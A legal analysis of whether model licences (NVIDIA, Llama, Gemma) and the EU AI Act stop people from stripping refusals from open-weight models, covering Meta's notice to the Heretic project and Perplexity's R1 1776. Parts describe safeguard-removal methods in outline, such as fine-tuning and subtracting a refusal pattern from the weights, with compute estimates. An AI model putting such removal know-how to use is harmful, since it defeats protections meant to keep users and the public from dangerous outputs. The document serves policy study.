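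The clause applies to those who "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a guardrail. It does not mention intent, so the hospital could lose its rights by accidentally weakening the model's refusals during ordinary fine-tuning.

The licence defines a guardrail as any technical limitation, safety guardrail, encryption, security, digital rights management or authentication mechanism "contained in the Model". Its definition of the model includes the weights, so safety training probably counts. The hospital could argue that the other items on the list are separate components that someone can switch off, unlike a learned tendency to refuse. But "any technical limitation" is broad, and most people would take a chatbot's guardrails to mean its refusals.

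The hospital keeps its rights if it installs a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". Suppose it lets the model discuss lethal doses but requires a password that only its toxicologists have. The licence lists authentication as a guardrail, and a password is appropriate for a hospital. NVIDIA could reply that a password is not substantially similar to a refusal, because it checks the user's identity rather than the content of the request. The hospital would be safer if it also added a filter for dangerous requests unrelated to medicine.

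A user who breaks the clause loses the rights automatically, with no warning and no time to correct the problem, but the clause does not make users promise to leave the guardrails alone. NVIDIA's separate Models Community License (2025) puts nearly the same words in a list of restrictions on users. The difference matters if weights have no copyright, because under the first clause the hospital would lose permission it never needed, and NVIDIA would struggle to identify a promise the hospital had broken.

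### How NVIDIA added the clause and dropped it

NVIDIA's first Open Model License (2024) had no clause against removing safeguards. By April 28, 2025, NVIDIA's revised text (2025) had one, but it made no exception for replacing them, so even a user who swapped the safeguards for better ones would have lost the right to use the model. The October version added that exception.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Open Model License (2025) does not contain the clause. It is dated December 15, the day the company launched the first of its Nemotron 3 models. The licence is irrevocable, except that users lose it if they bring a lawsuit claiming that the model or its output infringes a patent or copyright. According to VentureBeat and the newsletter article *Open-Source Speed Demon*, Nemotron 3 Super came out on March 11, 2026 under the October licence, which includes the guardrail clause. The model's Hugging Face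 page, NVIDIA (2026), later named the December licence.

NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026), released in April, has no guardrail clause either. In May the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, announced that NVIDIA would use its OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future Nemotron models. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the licence, which lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". The licence covers database rights as well as copyright and patents, which could help users in Europe.

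Some older models may still carry the clause. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) listed the Open Model License among at least six licences used across the Nemotron family. It also reported that NVIDIA's pages named three different licences for one model, Nemotron Parse. A user needs to check the terms of the particular model and keep a copy of them.

### Licences that restrict uses or nothing at all

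The terms for Google's older Gemma models allow modification but restrict use. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) forbids illegal uses and uses banned by a separate policy, which has prohibited attempts to circumvent safety filters. Anyone who shares one of these models, altered or not, must include these restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next user. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy, including altered ones.

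Gemma 4, released on April 2, 2026, was the first Gemma version under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). In the announcement, Google invited developers to build on and modify the models "however they see fit". The licence change did not apply to earlier versions.

OpenRAIL licences, which grew out of BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, require anyone who shares a model to pass on a list of forbidden uses to its recipients. They do not generally forbid removing safeguards, but they can prohibit legitimate uses. BLOOM's licence bans using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results, so a hospital could breach it without modifying the model.

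A developer that chooses an MIT or Apache licence cannot easily ban safeguard removal in a separate document. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant of rights and its complete list of redistribution conditions leave no room for limits on use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache and publishes a separate usage policy, but the model pages don't mention the policy.

In January 2026 the licences of the 500 most-downloaded models included the following:

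| Licence | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | 44.6% |
| MIT | 12.6% |
| NVIDIA's open licences | 2.0% |
| Other permissive licences | 2.2% |
| Custom licences with use restrictions, such as Llama and OpenRAIL | 17.8% |
| Gemma terms | 3.4% |

Chae and colleagues class NVIDIA's open licences as permissive, although at least one version ends a user's rights if they remove guardrails. Even if all ten NVIDIA models used that version, the clause would cover only one in fifty of the models studied.

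### Suing for copyright infringement

If copyright covers weights, a developer would rather sue for infringement than for breach of contract, because the remedies are stronger. To sue for infringement, it has to show that the user broke a condition of the licence, which is a term that the permission to copy depends on. Breaking a covenant, which is a promise that the permission doesn't depend on, normally supports only a contract claim.

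The leading case on free licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. A federal appeals court recognised that people who give software away can have an economic interest in the licence terms. It held that the notice requirements were conditions, partly because the licence gave permission "provided that" users met them. NVIDIA's wording is at least as strong, since it makes all the user's rights "explicitly conditioned on Your full compliance".

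However, strong wording alone does not make breaking a licence term copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, *World of Warcraft* players had agreed not to let software play for them. The court treated this as a covenant because a player who broke it did not infringe any of Blizzard's exclusive rights. Blizzard's ban on making derivative works, by contrast, did correspond to an exclusive right. The court applied Delaware law, which also governs NVIDIA's licence. Under that licence, most disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where federal judges must follow *MDY* on copyright.

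On that reasoning, NVIDIA could sue a user who changed the weights to remove refusals. It would have a weaker case against someone who got past the refusals with a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. NVIDIA could argue that the prompt ended the licence, so loading the model into memory afterwards was infringement. But the judges in *MDY* refused to let a developer treat any conduct it dislikes as infringement just because running software copies it into memory.

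A copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate, but generally only if it registered the work before the infringement began. An American developer must apply for registration before it sues, whatever remedy it seeks, and its application would have to identify a human author of the weights.

The developer could also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, but would need evidence of harm that money cannot repair. Although Jacobsen won his appeal, the trial court then refused him a preliminary injunction because he had not proved such harm.

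### Suing for breach of contract

If copyright does not cover the model, the developer must rely on a contract, which requires the user's agreement. NVIDIA's licence states that anyone who uses the model agrees to the licence. American courts do not always treat use as agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software from a page on which the licence appeared only if they scrolled past the download button. The court held that they had not agreed to the licence.

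Many model pages link to a licence instead of including it. According to NVIDIA, the pages for Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra contain no licence file, only a link to another website, where the text can change without any change to the model's page. A developer can more easily enforce a licence if people must click to accept it before downloading the model.

Licence terms are also easier to enforce against a user who has read them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio collected data from Register.com's website every day and admitted that it knew the site's terms. The court enforced those terms even though Verio had never clicked to accept them. A licence may therefore be easier to enforce against a hospital whose lawyers have studied it than against a hobbyist who never opened it.

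The developer must also have given something in return for the user's promise, which lawyers call consideration. Permission to use the weights is worth little if nobody needs it. The developer could argue that it supplied the file, and a court might well accept this if the developer hosts the download. This argument is weaker against someone who already had the file from another source.

Even a developer with a valid contract may recover very little. Damages for breach normally compensate for a loss, and a developer that gives its model away loses no sale when the hospital alters it. A private change inside the hospital does not harm the developer's reputation either. An injunction would be more useful, though NVIDIA's licence only specifies where the company may apply for one. Henderson and Lemley found that, apart from suspending accounts, no developer had tried to enforce its terms through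 penalties or injunctions.

### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

A developer that overcomes all these obstacles can still lose because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces equivalent or conflicting claims under state law, which includes contract law. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to those of a copyright owner, and American courts disagree about whether a contract can create such a right.

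*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) supports developers who want to enforce their licence terms. ProCD compiled telephone listings from thousands of directories and sold them on disks, with a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The listings had no copyright, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. It reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who made it, while copyright binds everyone. The software also showed Zeidenberg the licence on screen and made him accept it, which most model downloads do not do.

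The appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that it does not own, and its website's terms ban commercial copying. It accused Google of breaching those terms by taking its transcriptions. The court held that the contract claim was in substance a copyright claim and dismissed it. The ruling does not bind later panels of the same court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

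In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco rejected X's attempt to stop a company from copying and selling public posts. X's users own those posts, and X has only a nonexclusive licence to them. The judge thought X was trying to build a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. A developer with no copyright in its weights would be attempting something similar if it used a licence to forbid removing safeguards. NVIDIA and Google want their disputes heard in the same federal district, but other judges there do not have to follow the ruling, and X's claim concerned copying on a very large scale.

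A ban on modification is especially vulnerable to preemption by copyright law because it closely resembles the copyright owner's right to control adaptations. A ban on using the model to harass people is more likely to survive, since copyright gives no exclusive right over mere use. A developer without copyright in its model might therefore do better to forbid harmful uses than safeguard removal.

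The weakness of the copyright claim could help the developer enforce the licence as a contract, because section 301 displaces only rights in works of the general kind that copyright covers. The court in *ProCD* put telephone listings in that category even though copyright did not protect them. If a court found that weights fall outside the category altogether, for instance because no human wrote them, section 301 would not displace the contract claim. The reasoning in *Bright Data*, which rests on conflict with copyright policy, might still defeat that claim.

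### Unfair terms in Europe

European courts can strike out an unfair standard term even if the user clearly accepted it. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that was not individually negotiated does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The Directive protects only consumers, so it could help a hobbyist but not a hospital.

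A hobbyist in the EU would have strong grounds to object to NVIDIA's requirement to litigate in Santa Clara County, since the Court of Justice has treated a clause that sends consumers to the seller's home court as unfair. The guardrail clause is easier to defend because it has a legitimate purpose and the user can avoid its effect by installing a replacement guardrail. Its vagueness counts against it, because the Unfair Contract Terms Directive requires plain language and resolves doubts in the consumer's favour.

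German law lets judges review standard terms between businesses too. In 2004 the Munich Regional Court applied these rules to the GPL, a widely used free software licence, in a dispute between the programmer Harald Welte and the company Sitecom. The court upheld the term that automatically ends users' rights if they break the licence's conditions, partly because users could regain their rights by complying. NVIDIA's licence does not state that users who restore the guardrails regain their rights, so a German hospital could try to argue that the Munich ruling does not apply. It could also rely on *Top System*, under which a licence cannot ban all correction of errors in a program.

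### When somebody republishes the model

Licences bind people less and less as copies spread. Suppose that A releases a model under terms that restrict safeguard removal and have to travel with it. B removes the safeguards and republishes the altered model without the terms, and C downloads it from B. A's position under American law is roughly this:

| Claim | If copyright covers the weights | If it does not |
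|---|---|---|
| A against B | Infringement, if B broke a condition; perhaps breach of contract too | Breach of contract, if B made an enforceable promise |
| A against C | Infringement, unless C has permission from A | Normally none |

If copyright covers the weights, the uploader had permission to publish them only on the original developer's conditions, so uploading an altered model without those conditions infringes copyright. Anyone who downloads the altered model also makes a copy, and the uploader can't give them permission that the uploader doesn't have. The downloader's ignorance of this is no defence, though a court may reduce the damages.

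C's best argument is that A offers a licence directly to everyone. Gemma's terms cover the model "regardless of the source", so C could claim permission from Google, but only by accepting the restrictions. Under NVIDIA's licence, C could add that B, not C, removed the guardrails. NVIDIA would reply that it never licensed anyone to run a model without guardrails. The licence does not clearly settle this, and it lets B choose different terms for an altered model as long as B complies with NVIDIA's conditions.

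Suppose A releases a model to B, who shares it with C without the licence terms. If the weights have no copyright, A can sue B for failing to pass on the terms, provided B agreed to do so and the claim survives preemption. A has no contract claim against C, who promised A nothing. A might have another claim if C knew about B's contract and persuaded B to break it, but an ordinary download doesn't involve that. The terms therefore reach later users only if each person who shares the model passes them on.

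Some developers keep the original licence terms when they release a modified model. NVIDIA built its Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety model by fine-tuning Gemma 3, and released it under both OpenMDW-1.1 and Google's Gemma terms. But the original developer has the least reason to worry about large companies like NVIDIA, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

The answer may also differ by country. If British law protects weights as computer-generated works, A could sue C in London for a download that would not be an infringement in New York.

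### Private terms or public law

Chae and colleagues want developers to rely more on licences. They propose an adapted version of Apache 2.0 with an acceptable use policy, partly because existing safety laws concentrate on the largest models. They concede that developers can rarely detect violations or sue violators. But they think published terms can shape what users consider acceptable and give sites such as Hugging Face a reason to remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Clear terms could also reassure researchers who are unsure what a developer allows.

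Henderson and Lemley think courts have good reasons not to enforce many of these terms. Companies could use them to discourage honest research, hold back competitors and give themselves something like copyright in material they do not own. Henderson and Lemley accept that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse, and argue that statutes should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the bad ones. They point to San Francisco's city attorney, who sued website operators for using altered open models to make intimate images of people without consent. The developers of those models had brought no such cases.

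Henderson and Lemley have the stronger argument on safeguard removal. A person who alters a model to commit a crime is unlikely to worry about a licence, and can get an altered copy from somebody who never mentioned the licence. The hospital is the kind of user that reads and obeys the terms, so a private ban restrains it more than it restrains the criminal. Chae and colleagues' strongest point is that a hosting site can take down a model long before a legislature acts. But a site can do that under its own rules, whatever the developer's licence allows.

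Developers can also drop private terms whenever they want. Google dropped its use restrictions for Gemma 4 in April 2026, and within months NVIDIA released its largest Nemotron model under a licence that lets anyone remove the safeguards.

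## Meta's notice to the Heretic project, and the altered DeepSeek R1

Meta has kept its restrictions on Llama. In May 2026, a company representing Meta emailed a legal notice to the Heretic project, which publishes free software for removing models' refusals. The project took down the altered Llama models it had published. This may be the closest any developer has come to a court case over safeguard removal.

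Neither the notice nor its legal basis appears to be public. Outsiders know about the notice from the project's own statement, which Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* both summarise. Neither account mentions which right Meta relied on or which versions of Llama the project had altered. According to AI-RADAR, the project sarcastically congratulated Llama on ranking among the 200 best language models, behind 168 models from 23 competitors, and pointed out that Meta itself faces lawsuits over how it made Llama.

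The project removed only the copies it controlled, not any that other people had made and uploaded. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded these 13 million times (The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). These figures are his own, and the number of users could be far lower than 13 million. An NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), gives a separate count of over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing safeguards has become quick and cheap, even for people with little technical skill.

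### What the Llama licence allows and forbids

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets users copy, distribute and modify the model, including its weights, for free. The hospital could therefore train Llama on toxicology without asking Meta. If it published the altered model, it would have to include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama".

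The licence also requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which contains the term that safeguard removal most clearly breaches. The *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", to turn on functions that Meta has disabled, or to facilitate either. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clause, but the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* does not, so someone who only removes the refusals from Llama 3 probably breaks no term.

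This clause covers only intentional removal, so a hospital that weakened Llama's refusals by accident would not breach it. NVIDIA's guardrail clause and the equivalent clause in Meta's policy for its Chameleon model are not limited to intentional removal.

It is unclear whether the clause covers changes to Llama itself. The policy lists things that people may not use Llama to do, so a modifier could argue that it restricts only uses of the model. Meta could answer that a ban on enabling functions Meta has disabled makes little sense unless the ban covers Llama. The modifier's better argument is that the clause appears under a heading about violating "the law or others' rights". The hospital's change violates neither, unless the clause makes removal a violation by definition. Courts often read an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it.

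Llama 4 users in the EU may not have a licence at all. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, quotes a term that withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images and text, from people and companies based in the EU. A hospital in Brussels, for example, would then have to rely on the Software Directive, and would struggle to show that it had acquired the model lawfully.

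Meta may end the licence after any breach, and the user must then stop using and delete the "Llama Materials". It is uncertain whether this covers altered models. The licence defines the materials as Meta's own model and documentation, or any portion of them, and says that, as between Meta and a modifier, the modifier owns the modifications. But an altered model usually contains much of the original, so Meta would argue that the modifier must delete it too. By contrast, Google's older Gemma terms expressly require users to delete altered copies.

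### What Meta could claim against the altered models

If copyright protects model weights, infringement would be Meta's strongest claim. But the licence permits people to modify and distribute Llama, so Meta would have to explain why publishing an altered version was unauthorised. It could argue that the permission depended on obeying the use policy. The licence requires users to "adhere to" the policy but, unlike NVIDIA's terms, does not expressly make permission conditional on doing so. The licence also lets Meta end it after a breach, which suggests that the permission lasts until Meta withdraws it.

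Withdrawing permission is the simpler route. The licence sets no waiting period and gives users no chance to correct a breach, so an email from Meta's representative might be enough to end it. If the notice ended the licence, leaving the project's past uploads online would have infringed any copyright Meta holds, although the uploads themselves might have been lawful. The project would then have had a good reason to comply quickly, even if it thought it had done nothing wrong.

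Meta would not need copyright in the weights to bring a contract claim, but it would have to prove that the project had agreed to the licence. Under the licence, anyone who uses or distributes Llama accepts its terms, and a project that published altered Llama models did both. Such a project would struggle to claim that it had never noticed the terms. Like any developer of a free model, Meta would still face preemption and have difficulty proving a loss.

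Meta could also object to the use of its trademark on a model that helps people make weapons. But the licence requires people who modify Llama to put "Llama" in the new model's name, and it permits them to use the mark for that purpose. That permission would end with the licence, although American trademark law generally lets people use a name to say truthfully what a product is derived from. Renaming the model would resolve most of this objection.

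These claims are all weaker against people who only downloaded the altered models, because someone else removed the safeguards and Meta has not ended the downloaders' permission.

### What Meta could claim against the tool

The two accounts of the notice mention only Llama models, and the project left its software online. Meta would have a much weaker case against the software because publishing it does not copy any of Llama's weights.

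Meta could argue instead that the project helped Llama users infringe. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of a home video recorder because some people used it to copy films. The Supreme Court held that selling a product capable of substantial lawful uses is not infringement, even if some buyers infringe with it. Heretic has such uses if other models' licences allow users to remove safeguards. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed them from Gemma 4, whose Apache licence permits modification.

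The Supreme Court limited that defence in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), holding companies liable for distributing file-sharing software with the aim of promoting infringement. To rely on that ruling, Meta would need evidence that the project had encouraged people to infringe Meta's copyright in particular. General enthusiasm for uncensored models would not be enough, because removing refusals from most open-weight models infringes nobody's copyright if the licence allows it.

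The word "facilitate" in the use policy gives Meta a contract argument that most model developers lack. A toolmaker normally has no contractual obligations to a model's developer, but Heretic's maker had published altered Llama models and so had probably accepted Meta's terms. Meta could argue that supplying the software facilitates the removal of Llama's safety measures. But the policy governs the use of Llama, and writing or sharing a general program is not a use of Llama. Even if a court found a breach, the licence would only entitle Meta to end the project's access to Llama, not to have the software withdrawn.

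### How a takedown works without a ruling on copyright

Developers do not have to win a lawsuit to get a model taken offline. Section 512 of the Copyright Act protects websites from paying damages for material that their users upload, provided they remove it when a copyright owner complains. The procedure has four steps:

1. The copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the offending material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
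2. The host promptly removes the material and tells the person who uploaded it.
3. The uploader may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must also accept the authority of a US federal court.
4. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner has sued the uploader by then.

A host that ignores a valid notice is not automatically liable, but it loses the protection and may have to defend itself in court. Removing the material is safer. The host does not have to decide whether copyright covers model weights, and it has little reason to spend money on settling that question.

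Meta used this procedure in March 2023, after somebody leaked the weights of its first LLaMA model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which the firm OpSec Online sent to GitHub, named a single repository, llama-dl. The sender added that, judging from a sample, most of other users' copies infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

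Meta asserted in its notice that nobody could distribute LLaMA without its written permission. That claim would be false for later versions of Llama, because their licence offers permission to almost everyone. A takedown notice against an altered version of one of these later models would have to allege a breach of the licence, which a host cannot easily check.

Section 512 penalises some false claims, but it poses little risk to a developer claiming copyright in weights. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice must pay the resulting damages and legal costs. In *Online Policy Group v. Diebold* (2004), a federal judge in California held a maker of voting machines liable for notices it had sent over leaked staff emails, because no reasonable copyright owner could have believed that copyright protected the emails about faults in the machines. By contrast, a developer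 can honestly believe that it owns copyright in its weights, since no court has ruled otherwise. In *Lenz v. Universal* (2016), the appeals court for the western states required senders to consider fair use before sending a notice, but accepted an honest belief even if it is unreasonable. The penalty of perjury in the 2023 notice is narrower still, covering only the sender's authority to act for the owner of the right, as the section requires.

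A counter-notice is the uploader's best response, particularly to a claim as uncertain as this one. The developer would then have to sue within about two weeks to keep the model offline. Before suing, an American developer would also need the Copyright Office to rule on its application for registration, which a takedown notice does not require. A developer that doubted its copyright might prefer to let the model go back online. Henderson and Lemley recount that Meta gave up its 2023 campaign as people began to contest the notices.

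But an uploader who sends a counter-notice risks a lawsuit from a company with far more money, and an uploader in Germany has to accept the authority of an American court. Many people will give in even if they think they are right. In dbzer0's *AI Horde's AGPL3 hordelib receives DMCA take-down from hlky*, the developer of an open-source AI project describes a claim from a former contributor. He thought he had a "clear-cut case" and contested the claim, but still decided it was most prudent to remove the disputed files. Legal risk was not his only reason, because he also wanted nothing more to do with the contributor.

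Meta sent its 2026 notice to the Heretic project, and neither account of it mentions a notice to a host. Section 512 does not regulate letters sent directly to an alleged infringer, so the project could not have answered with a counter-notice. If the project had refused to comply, Meta could have sent a notice to Hugging Face. Hosts that want section 512's protection must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Several notices about Llama could therefore have led Hugging Face to close the project's account, which also held altered models that Meta had no claim to.

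### What hosts can decide for themselves

A host can also remove a model under its own rules, even if no one has infringed copyright. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that platforms such as Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. This would more clearly cover a model tuned to write phishing emails than one altered only to stop refusing requests. The second kind will help both toxicologists and poisoners, and the host can't see who is using it once it has been downloaded.

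GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers. It did not specifically mention tools for removing safeguards, but the same reasoning would seem to apply to them.

The project did not want to depend on these decisions. In a GitHub discussion, the Heretic Project said it was "under attack" from authoritarian attitudes to AI, without naming Meta. It worried that its code, models and community all relied mainly on American companies. It had already put a copy of the code on Codeberg, a German site, and it released the software over IPFS, a network that spreads files across many people's computers. Moving to Germany would not rule out takedowns, since hosts are also expected under EU law to act promptly once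 they know that material is illegal. Takedowns are harder on IPFS because there is no single host to notify.

The altered models are more vulnerable to removal than the software. Each release of Heretic is only 200 to 300 kilobytes, while a large model can run to tens or hundreds of gigabytes, and someone has to pay to host it. When the project wrote, nearly all the models were on Hugging Face, with a few on ModelScope in China. Pressure on Hugging Face, an American company, could therefore make most of them much harder to find, though it could not delete the copies on people's own machines.

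The project also depended heavily on Weidmann, who said in the same discussion that he was the only maintainer who could change its official code. But Heretic is licensed under the AGPL, a free software licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the code, so other people could continue the work without him.

### Perplexity's altered DeepSeek R1

In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, an altered version of DeepSeek's R1 model. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, R1 tended to avoid the question or give the official line. Perplexity trained it further to answer such questions. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

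Like the people who use Heretic, Perplexity changed a model's weights so that the model would answer questions its developer had trained it to avoid. Whether this counts as removing a safeguard depends on who decides which answers are harmful. China's government treats discussion of Tiananmen as a danger to public order, while Perplexity described R1's behaviour as censorship. Weidmann objects to American companies on similar grounds. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate.

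DeepSeek had no real basis for a copyright or contract claim against Perplexity, even if copyright protects weights, because it had released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Perplexity would have been in a weaker position under terms like those of Llama 4, which ban enabling functions that the developer has disabled. That ban applies to political answers as much as to instructions for making weapons. Someone who removes every refusal from an MIT-licensed model does not break the licence, even if the resulting model is dangerous.

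Public reaction depended much more than the licences did on which refusals were removed. R1 1776 caused far less alarm than tools such as Heretic. In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models without refusals, and one of them, Andy Ogles, warned afterwards that people could use such models to build weapons of mass destruction. A legislator who wanted to prevent that but still allow R1 1776 could not simply copy Meta's clause into a statute, because the clause does not distinguish between the two kinds of modification.

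## When the European Union treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no general ban on removing a model's safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, however, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Act mostly puts duties on a model's "provider", normally its developer. A person who changes somebody else's model heavily enough becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission judges this mainly by how much computation the change took. Removing safeguards takes very little computation, so people who do it almost never become providers this way.

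### What providers must do

A provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, which is typical for a model with a billion parameters (roughly, weights). When a developer uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site.

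According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the main provision, every provider must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give businesses that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

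Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Developers of open-source models don't have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and their licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission takes this to mean that anyone may alter the model without payment "or other restrictions", though it accepts proportionate safety terms that prohibit particularly dangerous uses. A ban on removing safeguards restricts modification rather than use, so a developer whose licence contains one may lose the exemption. Llama doesn't qualify in any case, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users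 to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission treats such thresholds as disqualifying.

The exemption gives developers a small incentive to allow modifiers to remove safeguards. But it doesn't give modifiers a right to do so, because a developer can forgo the exemption, keep its restrictions and write the documentation.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risks to public health, security, fundamental rights and the like that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce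 its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to them. A provider also cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains.

### The one-third threshold

The Act's preamble recognises that people may fine-tune a model into a new one. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not say who must then comply with it. The European Commission filled this gap with guidelines that treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

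This test applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by that provider never creates a new model, however much computation it uses.

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its training took roughly 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of toxicology notes, it uses 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. The hospital would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

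Some developers don't disclose how much computation they used. A modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead:

| Original model | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|
| With systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Any other general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so unless the Commission has designated it, the fixed threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 80 billion tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 5 trillion under the ordinary test. A company planning a very large modification has good reason to find out how its model was trained. The hospital has no such reason, because its fine-tuning uses about 1/8,000 of the compute at the lower threshold.

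A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered model does too, and the modifier must take on all the extra duties for such models.

The Commission appears to have kept the one-third test since July 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a year later, but its best-known changes concern high-risk systems and the ban on intimate images.

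### Why the test misses safeguard removal

The European Commission chose a test based on computation because many small businesses modify models and need a test that is simple to check. Computation is fairly easy to estimate, and it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. A modifier who uses a lot of computation has probably also used a lot of new data, which is what the copyright policy and training summary cover. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more computation on a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It also thought that an original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change a model's systemic risk.

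These reasons make sense for a company that adds a great deal of knowledge to a model, but removing safeguards need not add any. Information about poisons, for example, comes from the model's original training, and the modifier only has to stop the model from withholding it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 also used a compute test for modified models.

Some methods of removing safeguards need no training at all. Subtracting the refusal pattern takes about four operations per weight. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures are approximately:

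| Activity | Operations | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times the threshold |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/500,000 |
| Running the model on 50,000 tokens to find the refusal pattern | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 1/300 million |
| Subtracting the pattern from every weight | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1/7.5 trillion |

The Commission could lower the threshold a thousandfold and still miss everyone in the last three rows.

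The test may also cover people who have done very little. Hobbyists often blend two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Under the guidelines, the total for a blended model includes the computation used to train both sets of weights. If the Commission applied the same method to modifications, a hobbyist who averaged two similar models could cross the threshold.

The Commission has some room to go beyond the one-third test, because the test is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. The underlying criterion is whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Recital 110 in the Act's preamble lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who removes the safeguards from one of the most advanced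 models and publishes the result has become its provider.

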